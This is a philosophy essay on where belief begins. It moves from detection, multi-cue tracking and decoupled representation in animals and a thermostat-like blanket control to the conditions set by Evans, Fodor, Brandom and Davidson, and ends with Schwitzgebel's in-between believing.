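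## Tracking by several cues and representation detached from the stimulus

A thermostat that corrects for sunlight is more reliable than a plain one, but it still uses the corrected reading for only one thing. The philosopher Kim Sterelny treats better information and more ways of using it as separate improvements. His *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) describes how evolution could have turned simple detectors into states much like beliefs. The sequence starts with detection by a single cue, followed by robust tracking, which uses several cues to follow one thing, and then "decoupled" representation, which can guide many responses.

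### From one cue to several

Cockroaches escape from toads by responding to the gust of air that a toad's head makes as it strikes. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, uses this example to explain Sterelny's notion of a detection system, which links one signal to one response. Such systems work well in "transparent" environments, where a simple cue reliably indicates something that matters to the animal, but less well in "translucent" ones, where a predator and a harmless animal may look alike, or two equally good foods may look different.

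Other animals do much to make an environment translucent. As Browne explains in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, they often gain by hiding information from their rivals or giving false signals. A cuckoo, for example, lays its egg in a reed warbler's nest. If warblers rejected eggs by size alone, cuckoos with smaller eggs would leave more offspring, until warblers could no longer tell the eggs apart by size. But reed warblers also use when an egg appears and whether they have seen a cuckoo nearby, so a cuckoo has to defeat several cues at once.

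A household device can have the same problem even though it has no enemies. McCarthy (1983), in *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket whose control senses the temperature of the room. According to the instructions, a control left on a window sill in a cold draught will "think" the entire room is cold and make the bed too hot. McCarthy argued that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks around "think".

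Suppose the room is at 20 degrees, but the draught keeps the air around the control at 14. We add an infrared sensor that measures the far wall and reads 20. The two readings differ, so we know something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. If we also put a sensor in the bed frame, and it reads 19, the control can use the middle reading, 19, and the draught no longer makes it overheat the bed.

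If each sensor gives a misleading reading one night in ten, independently of the others, at least two will do so on only 2.8% of nights (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The improvement depends on this independence. If the bed is also by the open window, one draught could chill two sensors and make the control wrong again.

With the extra cues, the control's state tracks the room's temperature instead of the temperature of the air on the window sill. Perceptual constancy can achieve something similar by correcting a single reading. But however many sensors we add, the state "too cold" still only warms the blanket. The control can't use it to shut the window or to infer that somebody opened it.

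### One state with many uses

A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert, depending on the circumstances. Sterelny calls this "response breadth" and uses it as his test for decoupled representation. He thinks hostile surroundings, especially social ones, favour such representation too. A companion can be an ally in the morning and a rival in the afternoon, so no single response to it is always right.

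Sterelny also conjectures that decoupled states should be more accurate. A detector that only triggers escape can be useful despite many false alarms, because fleeing from nothing is less harmful than being eaten. If a state guides many different actions, false alarms are less clearly preferable to misses. This would bring decoupled states closer to beliefs, since to believe something is to take it to be true.

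Autzen tests the argument with a simple model. A correct response is worth 1, a needless escape 0.5 and a failure to escape 0.1. A jumpy detector gives false alarms on 10% of safe occasions and misses 5% of predators, while a calm one gives 5% false alarms and misses 10%. If a predator is present half the time, the jumpy detector scores better, by 0.953 to 0.943. If a predator is present only 1% of the time, the calm one scores better, by 0.974 to 0.950. The two would do equally well at about 36%, so which detector evolves depends on how common predators are as well as how harmful each error is. Autzen also finds that reducing errors is usually still beneficial when a state is only loosely connected to behaviour, but less so than when the connection is tight. Decoupling may therefore go with greater accuracy, but in this model it weakens selection for accuracy.

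Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, raises a problem for response breadth. The monkey may have separate representations for a distant eagle, a nearer one and an imminent attack, each with its own fixed response. Sterelny answers that the representation of the eagle as such still has no fixed response. Papineau prefers instead to test whether the same state leads to different actions when the animal wants different things. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree might shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry.

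Even this evidence would need careful interpretation, because the animal might respond to the shade in one case and the fruit in the other. Frogs seem to work this way. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape threats, and damage to the visual system can affect one of these abilities without affecting the others.

Papineau's test excludes the frog but is easy for a machine to pass. Suppose that when its one sensor reads cold, the blanket control warms the bed on a comfort setting and closes an air vent on an economy setting. The same state now leads to different actions that serve different goals, though the control is only slightly more complicated.

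### Cued and detached representations

A state can also represent something that isn't present. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, introduces this idea by comparing a snake with a cat. The snake uses sight or heat to strike a mouse, smell to find it afterwards, and touch to locate its head for swallowing. If the mouse dies in front of the snake's eyes, the snake still follows the scent trail. A cat combines what it sees, hears and smells, and it will wait outside a hole for a mouse it can't perceive.

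Gärdenfors calls a representation *cued* if something in the present or recent situation triggers it. When a cat hears crunching in a closet and comes to believe there is a mouse inside, its representation is cued, even if there is no mouse. A *detached* representation needs no such trigger. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves and returns to fish for termites with it. While the chimpanzee is looking for a twig, neither the finished tool nor the hill has to be in view.

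He doesn't claim a sharp line between the two. A cat might wait at a mouse-hole for a minute or an hour, and there is no particular minute when a recent trigger becomes an old one, so detachment in this sense is a matter of degree.

The philosophers Andy Clark and Rick Grush suggest how representation detached from the stimulus could have grown out of ordinary control of the body. If your hand is moving at one metre per second and signals from it take a tenth of a second to reach the brain, your hand has moved ten centimetres by the time they arrive. An *emulator* is an internal model that receives a copy of the command to the muscles and predicts the feedback, so the brain can adjust the movement without waiting.

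Grush argues that the brain can also run an emulator off-line, without moving the body, and that this is how we imagine moving. During a real reach, the emulator stands in for a hand that is present, and feedback soon corrects the emulator. In imagination there may be no movement to provide feedback. The same mechanism can therefore be more or less detached, depending on how the brain uses it.

A system can even be completely cut off from what it tracks. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, imagine one that has no senses and copes with its environment by continuously simulating it. We could build a blanket control like this, with a clock instead of a thermometer and a program that models the room as starting at 20 degrees at 11 p.m. and cooling by half a degree an hour. At 6 a.m. it would treat the room as being at 16.5 degrees. It would work well on ordinary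 nights, but if someone left the heating on, nothing would correct its estimate. It is more detached than the original control but worse at tracking the temperature.

### States that describe and direct

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argues that many simple representations both describe how things are, as an inventory does, and direct action, as a shopping list does. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call describes where the food is and directs them to come and eat. The chicks can act on the call directly, without first forming a belief about the food, recalling that they want to eat and inferring that they should go.

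Millikan thinks such states are more primitive than beliefs and desires. To use a pure description or a pure goal, an animal must combine one with the other, which requires some practical inference. If the blanket control's state represents anything, it is a pushmi-pullyu, since "the room is cold" and "warm the bed" are two descriptions of the same state.

Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if teleosemantics treats simple representations this way, it must treat all representations this way, including beliefs. Millikan's example of an umbrella suggests a reply. A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help someone stay dry or infer whether a friend has returned it. How she uses the belief depends on her other beliefs and desires, whereas the hen's call always has the same function.

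A representation can be detached from the stimulus and still be tied to a fixed response, as honeybees show. There is evidence that a bee marks the position of distant nectar on an internal map after following another bee's dance. Millikan points out that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu.

### Rats that learned before they were fed

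In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put rats through a maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11 on. The rats that never found food improved only slightly, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. But Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, after finding food just once, the third group did as well as the group that had found it every day.

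Researchers usually conclude that the switched rats had learned the layout before they had any reason to use it. This supports the claim that their representation of the layout was decoupled from the response. It is weaker evidence that the representation was detached from the stimulus, since the rats were in the maze when they used what they had learned.

The simplest rival explanation is that rats learn only connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes the favoured comparison with a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. If food strengthens these connections gradually, one meal shouldn't have been enough to make the rats perform well. A defender could answer that leaving the maze was a small reward, so the rats had already formed useful habits and food only gave them a reason to perform well. The unfed rats improved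 slightly, which gives this answer some support.

A more recent proposal accepts latent learning but does without a map. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models a rat that stores, for each place, how soon and how often it tends to reach other places from there. To find the value of a place, the rat multiplies these figures by the rewards and adds up the results:

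V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is how much the rat expects to visit place s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward at s′. Suppose each further step reduces a visit's weight by a tenth. If the goal box is usually two steps from the correct turning and six steps from a blind alley, the weights for the goal are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. Before day 11 the reward is zero, so both places have zero value. If the reward becomes 1, the values become 0.81 and 0.53, so after one meal the rat has a reason to take the correct turning.

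This makes the rat's knowledge depend on the routes it happened to take, which fits evidence that how rats explore beforehand affects how well they learn later. It also casts doubt on the idea that latent learning proves rats have a map they can use to find shortcuts. Tolman's best-known evidence for shortcuts came from another apparatus, and *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* finds that the result replicates poorly. But a rat with only these stored figures would still have information that isn't tied to one response, because the same figures would favour different turnings if the food moved to another box.

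### Jays that remember when food will rot

The scrub jay, a bird that hides food and comes back for it, provides better evidence of detachment from the stimulus. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let hand-raised jays hide wax worms, which they prefer but which rot, and peanuts, which keep. The birds searched for the food either 4 or 124 hours later. *Time in mind* explains that the delays differed by exactly five days, so both tests took place at the same time of day.

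Birds that had learned that worms rot searched for worms after 4 hours but for peanuts after 124 hours. Birds that had only ever found fresh worms searched for worms after both delays. The experimenters removed all the food before the tests, so the birds couldn't be following its smell.

The jays were therefore using information about food they had hidden up to five days earlier and that was no longer there. It is less clear whether their memories were detached in Gärdenfors's sense, because the sight of the tray may have triggered them. If a jay had to see the tray before it could remember the worms, its representation of them would be cued, even though the worms were absent.

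A simpler explanation is that the jays avoided worms in trays that seemed less familiar, without remembering when they hid anything. The researchers tested this by letting jays hide worms on one side of a tray 120 hours before or after they hid peanuts, and the results counted against it. A bird might still judge each cache's age by how faint its memory of the cache is. This would track time more crudely than remembering a sequence of events, but the bird would still need a lasting record of which food was where.

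The birds can also change how they use their memory of a cache. *Why might animals remember?* reports that when jays discover that a food has rotted at an unexpected rate, they update their predictions about other food of that kind. The memory of a cache seems to combine with something the bird learned from other food, which goes beyond storing information for later. A new association between a food and a delay might explain part of the change, but the bird still has to apply it to the places where it hid that food.

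### One scale or several

These markers don't form a single scale, because a system can gain any one of them without the others. The versions of the blanket control show this:

| System | Uses several cues | Works without a trigger from its object | Has several uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original control | No | No | No |
| Control with three sensors | Yes | No | No |
| Control with a clock and no sensors | No | Yes | No |
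| One-sensor control with two settings | No | No | Yes |
| Ana's belief about the milk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Although Ana's belief outranks every control in the table, the markers don't put everything from thermostats to people on a single scale. There is no fact about whether the control with three sensors ranks above the one with the clock until we decide how much each marker counts, and none of these theories gives a way to decide that.

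Browne describes robust tracking and response breadth as separate dimensions, the first concerning a system's inputs and the second its outputs. They match the two halves of Bennett's unity condition, which requires variety in both the triggers and the movements. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes six things that philosophers have meant by "decouplable". Ward adds that states that direct action can also be decoupled from particular behaviour. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. The intention represents getting the ingredient because it can bring about that outcome in different ways.

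The dimensions may still tend to evolve together. An animal that can use information in many ways has more to gain from storing it, and stored information is more useful if it is accurate. But this pattern would result from natural selection, so engineers can build systems that have one dimension to a high degree and another to a low degree.

### Detachment and belief

Detachment is the best candidate among these markers for showing where belief begins, since beliefs can concern absent things and guide many actions. But it doesn't seem to be sufficient. The clock-driven control doesn't depend on the stimulus, and the control with two settings isn't tied to a fixed response. A machine that combined the two designs would have both kinds of independence and still be a very poor candidate for a believer. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*,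 makes a similar objection about animals, arguing that Sterelny's definition fails to capture belief-like states and applies throughout the multicellular animals. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny's account against this criticism, but accepts that it gives few details of how simple control gradually becomes complex control.

Detachment doesn't seem to be necessary either. When Ana opens the fridge and sees milk, she believes there is milk in front of her, and the milk causes the belief. She would seem to have this belief even if she couldn't keep it after closing the door. Suppose an injury makes her forget what is in the fridge whenever she looks away. While she is looking, she can still say there is milk, reach for it and conclude that her flatmate won't go shopping. It would be very odd to deny that she believes there is milk.

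A better reply is that detachment is a condition on believers, not on each of their beliefs. Ana's conclusion is about a flatmate who is out and a shopping trip that hasn't happened, so she can draw it only if some of her other states are detached. Without them, she could still react to the milk but could infer very little from it.

This reply also explains what the machines lack. The control with the clock and the two settings can combine "cold" with a setting to select an action, but it can't combine "cold" with "it was warm an hour ago" to conclude that someone has opened a window. We could add that inference to its program, and another about who opened it. Each addition would make the control's state a little more like a premise, but we can't tell from detachment how many additions it would need to count as one.

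## Requiring concepts, inference or language for belief

Several philosophers have tried to explain what makes a stored state usable as a premise in reasoning. They require a believer to have other related beliefs, to recombine its concepts, to answer for its claims, or to know what a belief is.

### Mrs T and the loss of surrounding beliefs

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich (1983) describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she often talked about it. In her seventies her memory began to fail, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she forgot the difference between the Senate and the House, and then who George Washington was.

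Some weeks before she died, she could still reply that McKinley was assassinated if someone asked what had happened to him. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or whether she herself had died. Almost everyone Stich asked thought that she no longer believed McKinley was assassinated. Their reasoning seems to be this:

1. Nobody can believe that a person was assassinated without some idea of what an assassination is.
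2. Mrs T has no idea what an assassination is.
3. So she doesn't believe that McKinley was assassinated, though she says so.

Stich was arguing against the theory that a belief is a sentence stored in the brain, and that how it would interact with other sentences determines which belief it is. Suppose Mrs T's illness left "McKinley was assassinated" intact and only erased the sentences related to it. If someone restored them, the surviving sentence would interact with them just as it used to, so the theory implies that she still has the belief.

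A defender of the theory could accept this and say that we mistake the loss of many other beliefs for the loss of this one. But it is hard to see what the surviving belief does for her. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug-and-play devices*, says that each concept in a thought gives access to a rich body of information. His concept of Paris, for example, lets him recall that Paris is the capital of France, whereas Mrs T's word "assassinated" gives her access to no such information.

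People who believe that boron is an element but know almost nothing else about it seem to be a counterexample to the first premise. They leave the details to chemists, so perhaps Mrs T can leave the details to historians. However, we deny that someone has a belief only when their ignorance is very deep. Mrs T has forgotten what death is, whereas the people who believe that boron is an element know that an element is some sort of substance.

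There is no obvious point at which understanding becomes deep enough for belief. Stich was strongly inclined to think that his eight-year-old son, who asserted that E = mc², did not have the belief that a physicist expresses in the same words. He also imagined future scientists with radically different beliefs about hydrogen, who say that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. When he asked whether they share our belief about the Hindenburg, most people felt that the answer was "yes and no". Stich's *Reply to Egan* describes his 1983 account as one on which content attributions are vague and depend on the context and the observer, so the account sets only a vague minimum for belief.

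This requirement is also a minimum for having a particular belief, so Mrs T can fail to meet it and still have other beliefs. When Stich asked her whether an assassinated person dies, she answered that she used to know all that but couldn't remember. She seems to have believed, correctly, that she had forgotten.

### Evans's Generality Constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a condition on having any thoughts at all. Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows:

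1. To think that the fridge is cold, Ana must use two abilities, one for thinking about the fridge and one for thinking of things as cold.
2. If these are separate abilities, she can combine each of them with her other abilities of the same kind.
3. So if she can also think that the kitchen is messy, she can think that the fridge is messy and that the kitchen is cold.

Someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can generally also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Evans called this the Generality Constraint. The person only has to be able to think the new combinations, not believe them.

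The first premise may beg the question against simple creatures. The electric blanket control has a state that we describe as "the room is cold", but it can't represent anything else as cold or anything else about the room. So we have no reason to divide its state into a part for the room and a part for coldness. Someone who still thinks the state is a belief could say that only *our* thoughts have parts. A defender of Evans has to reply that without parts, nothing makes the state a thought about the room in particular, rather than a signal that turns on the heating.

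The second premise is too strong if it requires every possible combination. *The generality of particular thought* rejects two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. If the weaker version requires only a reasonable range of combinations, its threshold is vague, since nothing fixes exactly how many combinations are reasonable.

Recombining words is not enough to meet the constraint, since Mrs T could presumably also learn to say "Washington was assassinated". According to Sainsbury's *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (2025), Evans thought that learning to use a name to refer to someone is easy, but thinking about that person is intellectually demanding. Sainsbury points out that these two claims seem to conflict if learning to use a name is enough to let us think about its bearer.

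### Systematicity and limited recombination

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar observation about actual minds. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and they contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book, which could teach someone one of these sentences without the other. They argued:

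1. The ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others that rearrange the same parts.
2. The best explanation is that minds store representations built from reusable parts, as sentences are built from words.
3. So thinking uses representations with this kind of structure.

They meant this as an empirical claim about how minds work, including animal minds. It sets a threshold for belief only if we add the premise that no state without reusable parts could be a belief. Dennett would reject that premise, since he judges whether something is a believer by the patterns in its behaviour.

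The philosopher Elisabeth Camp challenges the inference that thoughts with reusable parts must be structured like sentences, and one of her examples is baboons. Female baboons inherit their rank from their mothers, so whole families outrank others, and females are also ranked within each family. Thore Bergman and colleagues (2003) played recordings that made it sound as though a low-ranking female was threatening a higher-ranking one. Baboons reacted more strongly when the two females came from different families than when they came from the same one.

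Camp argues that a branching diagram, like a family tree, could store this knowledge as well as sentences could. Even a simple ranked list of the 20 females in a group settles which of the 20 × 19 = 380 thoughts of the form "*a* outranks *b*" are true. Swapping two neighbouring names turns "*a* outranks *b*" into "*b* outranks *a*". But the list can't represent that either *a* or *b* is the top female without specifying which, and it can't represent that the figs are ripe.

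Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the names in the list are reusable parts too. That seems right, and it defends their conclusion that thought has structure, but not the claim that the structure must be like a sentence's.

A creature can therefore recombine concepts thoroughly in one area and not at all elsewhere. Suppose it can think about five companions and five foods, and has four social concepts and four food concepts. If it applies the social concepts only to companions and the food concepts only to foods, it can form 5 × 4 + 5 × 4 = 40 of the 10 × 8 = 80 combinations.

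Evans exempted combinations that don't make sense from his generality constraint. "That fig is my rival" may be one of them, in which case the creature can think everything the constraint requires. Camp argues against the exemption on the grounds that we understand strange combinations well enough to draw conclusions from them. For example, if Julius Caesar is a prime number, he isn't divisible by three unless he is three. Without the exemption, the creature has half of the required thoughts.

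If a creature can have beliefs about its companions' social lives and about its food, but none that mix the two, it doesn't follow that it half-believes anything. It seems more natural to say that it has ordinary beliefs about each subject. Gaps in what a creature can think are a better reason for doubt when they are haphazard. If it could think that *a* outranks *b* and that *b* outranks *c*, but could never think that *c* outranks *a* or that *a* outranks *c*, we might suspect that we had wrongly divided its states into parts.

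Camp thinks that conceptual thought also requires some independence from the present stimulus. A creature that only responds to what is in front of it has little need to recombine its representations, because the right combinations are already present in what it perceives. Quilty-Dunn rejects this requirement, arguing that concepts are representations of a certain sort and that perception contains them before a creature can use them in inference. If this is right, a creature could have concepts without being able to reason. It would still lack beliefs if, as most philosophers assume, beliefs have to guide inference.

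### Brandom on giving reasons

Robert Brandom starts from inference. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he compares a person with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it doesn't treat what it says as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green". For Brandom, these connections make the difference between a noise and a claim. His argument, in outline, is:

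1. To believe something is to take on a commitment to what follows from it, and to owe reasons for it if someone challenges it.
2. Only someone who can tell what supports a claim, what follows from it and what it rules out can take on such a commitment.
3. These judgements can be correct or incorrect only within a practice in which people hold one another to their commitments.
4. So only those who take part in giving and asking for reasons have beliefs.

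Brandom describes speakers as keeping score of each other's commitments. For example, if Ana says there is milk in the fridge, her flatmate may rely on this when promising a guest white coffee. If the fridge turns out to be empty, Ana has to withdraw the claim or explain the mistake.

The first premise describes assertions better than beliefs. Ana may believe her flatmate is dishonest without ever saying so, and nobody can challenge a belief they don't know she has. Brandom can answer that she would owe reasons if she did say it. But then her ability to give reasons is what matters, and that ability might rest on beliefs she already had.

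Creatures that can't give reasons also seem to make inferences, which is a problem for the second premise if "can tell" means "can say". The Stoic Chrysippus supposedly described a dog that follows a scent to where three roads meet. After sniffing two and finding no scent, the dog runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that its quarry went one of three ways, and not the first or the second. But it may only have learned to avoid roads without a scent.

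Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey (2016) separated these explanations in an experiment with children. They hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups, then showed that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, but each cup in the other pair has only a 50% chance of containing one. A child who merely avoids the empty cup should pick the certain one a third of the time. Children aged three and over did better than that, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not.

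Two-and-a-half-year-olds can't yet solve the puzzle with four cups, but they already tell people what they want and where things are, and few parents would conclude that they have no beliefs. Brandom could agree, since he doesn't require any particular inference. But then mastery of a claim's inferential role is a matter of degree. A trainer could teach the parrot one inference at a time, starting with "That's coloured", and there is no particular lesson after which it would clearly understand "red".

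The third premise requires other people as well as inferences. It is the hardest to accept, because Ana seems capable of being wrong about the milk even if she is the last person alive. A defender of Brandom can reply that an empty fridge may frustrate her, but it shows she was mistaken only if she treats it as a reason against what she thought, and people learn from others to treat things as reasons. But even if she learned this from others, that doesn't show why she would lose the ability on finding herself alone.

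If being a believer were purely a social status, its threshold could be as sharp as the legal age for signing contracts, which is fixed even though people's judgement matures gradually. No community has set such an age for belief. Parents come to treat a child's noises as claims little by little, often before the child can do much to defend them.

### Davidson on surprise and error

Davidson also made belief depend on other people, but his argument went by way of the concept of belief. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs it from two of his papers:

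1. Any creature that hopes, fears or wants that something be so also has beliefs.
2. Any creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Any creature that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. So only creatures with a language have hopes, fears, wants or beliefs.

Few of Davidson's critics dispute the first premise, that attitudes such as fear require beliefs. To fear that the milk has gone off, Ana needs some beliefs about milk. The second premise, that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, is more surprising. Digesting food doesn't require the concept of digestion, and it isn't obvious why belief should be different.

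Davidson used surprise to argue that having beliefs requires the concept of belief. Suppose Ana opens the fridge and is surprised to find no milk. He held that she must notice a contrast between what she believed before and what she believes now, so she must have a belief about a belief. A creature that merely replaced one state with another would never take itself to have been wrong. Davidson also thought that a creature can take a claim to be true only if it grasps that the claim might be false.

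One can object that Ana may be thinking only about the milk. The thought "There was milk here yesterday, and now there isn't" is not about beliefs. Davidson can reply that this thought is about a change in the fridge, whereas her surprise is about what she expected to find this morning. This reply is plausible for adults, but it assumes that belief requires this reflective form of surprise.

Davidson supported the third premise with what he called triangulation. Couto (2022) explains it with a teacher and a learner who respond both to an object and to each other. If a child says "cat" when a cat appears, the causes of the child's word include the cat, the light it reflects and the pattern on the child's retina. The teacher also responds to the cat, and Davidson argued that the word is about this shared cause. Without a second person, there would be no grounds for choosing one cause over the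 others. He also thought that a person gets the idea of objective truth from sharing a world with someone else and knowing that they share it.

Roskies finds two gaps in the triangulation argument. First, two creatures could coordinate their responses to an object by acting together, without speaking. Second, a creature has to recognise the other as part of the outside world before it can learn from their disagreements, so triangulation seems to presuppose the idea of objectivity it is supposed to explain.

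Her main objection is that "the concept of belief" can mean different things. On a demanding reading, having the concept means understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Psychologists test this by telling children a story, such as one in which Ana puts milk in the fridge and goes out, and her flatmate moves it to a cupboard. They then ask where Ana will look for it. Many researchers think children can't answer such questions correctly until they are about four. But three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and we have no doubt that they have beliefs, so the second premise would be false. Some experiments suggest that infants can track false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the third premise would be false instead.

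On a modest reading, having the concept of belief means only grasping that things may not be as one takes them to be. Surprise should be good evidence of this, as Davidson suggested. In experiments by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched someone put one toy behind a screen and then another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. If the infants were surprised, surprise doesn't require language, so the third premise is false on the modest reading too. Roskies concludes that the premises can all be true only if "the concept of belief" changes meaning between them.

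Davidson's best reply is that looking longer shows only that the infants detected a mismatch. The clock-driven blanket control could do that too if it had a thermometer. If its program estimated 16.5 degrees at 6 a.m. and the thermometer read 20, the control could adopt the thermometer's reading. It would then have corrected an error without any idea that it had made one, and perhaps the infants did something similar.

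The reply is fair, but it leaves Davidson without his behavioural test, because we could not tell whether the infants were surprised without knowing what they were thinking. It also suggests that a grasp of error could develop in stages. The control could start keeping a record of its bad estimates, rely on its clock less when the record was poor, and eventually search for the cause of a mismatch. A child who did all of this but had not yet said "I was wrong" would be hard to place on either side of Davidson's line.

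### Between mindlessness and thought

*Davidson's Challenge* quotes a passage from Davidson's essay *The Emergence of Thought* about a child who utters a few words in appropriate situations. Davidson says that we will fail if we try to describe what is going on in the child's head, because we don't have the right sort of words. We have vocabularies for mindless nature and a vocabulary for thought, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between".

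This concedes that something is in between. We lack words for it, but Davidson had a reason not to say that the child *partly* believes that there is a cat in the tree. As Couto explains, he thought that no one could have a belief about trees without many related beliefs, for example that trees grow and have leaves. If the child has few of these, "partly" doesn't help, because we would still be attributing our thought about trees to the child, only to a lesser degree.

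Couto illustrates the problem with a dog, Fido, whose owner is the President of the United States. Fido wags his tail when his owner comes home. We can explain this by saying he believes that his owner is home, or equally well by saying he believes that the President is in the White House. We can't tell from Fido's behavior which description matches how he thinks of the man.

This is a good reason to be careful about the words we use for Fido's beliefs, but Roskies asks whether all of our own beliefs have definite contents. If some don't, indefinite content can't disqualify Fido from having beliefs. Davidson also gave no fixed list of the beliefs needed to think about trees. The web of belief can therefore grow gradually, and it is unclear why someone could not become a believer gradually too. In *Demystifying Davidson*, Hutto and Satne (2018) find the same tension throughout his work, between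 a strand that sets thought apart from the rest of nature and one that tries to place thought within nature.

According to Couto, Davidson's arguments were meant to show only that we could never confirm that creatures without language think, not that they don't. On this reading, Davidson set a threshold for justified attributions of belief but left open where belief itself begins. This position is awkward for an interpretationist, who can hardly accept beliefs that no interpreter could confirm. Couto argues that the difficulty doesn't defeat Davidson's theory of mind.

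### Representing without believing, and reasoning without perceiving

Burge's bee, which perceives flowers but has no beliefs about them, could fail every condition in this section. Heck argues that conceptual states meet the Generality Constraint but perceptual states don't, so the two must have different kinds of content. Duhau's *Conceptuality and Generality* (2009) criticises that argument.

Burge and Evans disagree about what it takes for a belief to be about an object. Evans argued that a causal connection with the object is not enough, and Burge has criticised his reasoning. Grush replies in *Understanding Evans* that Burge's criticisms rest on misunderstandings of Evans.

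A system could also meet some of the higher conditions but fail the lower one. Suppose a program with no sensors stores sentences about Ana's flat. It derives "The flatmate will go shopping" from "The milk has run out" and "If the milk has run out, the flatmate will go shopping". It can combine any name with any predicate, and it rejects sentences that contradict what it has stored. It handles these inferences far better than Mrs T handles her sentence about McKinley. But it has no perceptual constancy, because it receives no stimulation from the flat.

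Davidson would deny that this program has beliefs about milk, despite its command of sentences, because it has never responded to milk alongside anyone else. A shared encounter like this can't be required for every belief. Ana never met McKinley, and her belief that he was assassinated comes from sentences she has read or heard. But she has met other people and knows what it is for someone to die, while the program has only more sentences to explain what "milk" means.

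## Whether believing has borderline cases

We might hesitate to say that a program with no sensors believes there is milk in Ana's fridge, because we aren't sure that it believes anything. We have no such doubt about Ana, so if it can still be unclear whether an ordinary adult like her believes some particular thing, the reason can't be that she is an unusual candidate for having beliefs.

### Juliet and the forgotten surname

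Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. When one of them makes a clever comment, she is more surprised than if a white student had made it, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this and try to correct it.

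If someone wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes the races are equal. If a black student is wondering whether to take her class, it seems fair to say that she doesn't believe this. Schwitzgebel calls her state "in-between" believing because neither answer works as a general description.

Another of Schwitzgebel's examples concerns forgetting, and Rowbottom (2007) retells it in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* in order to criticise it. As a first-year student, Schwitzgebel lived across the hall from someone called Konstantin and had a full belief about what Konstantin's surname was. By the age of eighty, he will have forgotten Konstantin entirely. In the years between, he will remember the surname in some situations and not in others. It would be odd if the belief vanished at one particular moment.

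### Matching part of a profile

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) sets out a theory to fit such cases. A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something in certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. We associate each belief with a large cluster of dispositions, including, in Ana's case, a tendency to *feel* surprised if she finds no milk. On this account, to believe something is just to match that cluster closely enough and in the respects that matter, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

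Which respects matter depends on why we are asking. Suppose a girl has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We might say she believes it if we are predicting her score in a quiz on dates, but not if we want to know whether she thinks Europeans landed there, even though her state of mind is the same in both cases.

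Rowbottom objects that a person can lack much of a belief's profile and still plainly have the belief. Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin will normally warn other skaters. A prankster keeps quiet because he wants to see them fall through, but he has no doubt that the ice is thin.

Schwitzgebel answers that some deviations are excused. The prankster would warn people if he didn't want to see them fall in, so his silence doesn't count against his having the belief. Nothing similar excuses Juliet's deviations, which occur in many kinds of situation and include her judgements about individual people. Schwitzgebel admits that he has no general rule for telling which deviations are excused, so his account relies on our judgement where we might have wanted guidance.

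He also argues that other theories of belief leave room for in-between cases. Philosophers who think that a belief is a sentence stored in the brain often talk about a "belief box", which a sentence is either in or not. But they also hold that a stored sentence is a belief only if the rest of the mind uses it in the right ways, and a mind can use it in some of those ways without the others. Mrs T's sentence about McKinley could be an example.

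### Why a credence of 0.5 is different

Schwitzgebel's example of Geraldine shows that people like Juliet are not simply unsure. Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but she is sure of it when he slouches in at 2 a.m. with bloodshot eyes.

Suppose Geraldine's credence that Adam smokes is 0.05 at lunch and 0.95 at night. Her average credence is 0.5, the same as that of a parent who has no idea either way. But that parent would hesitate on both occasions, and Geraldine wouldn't hesitate on either.

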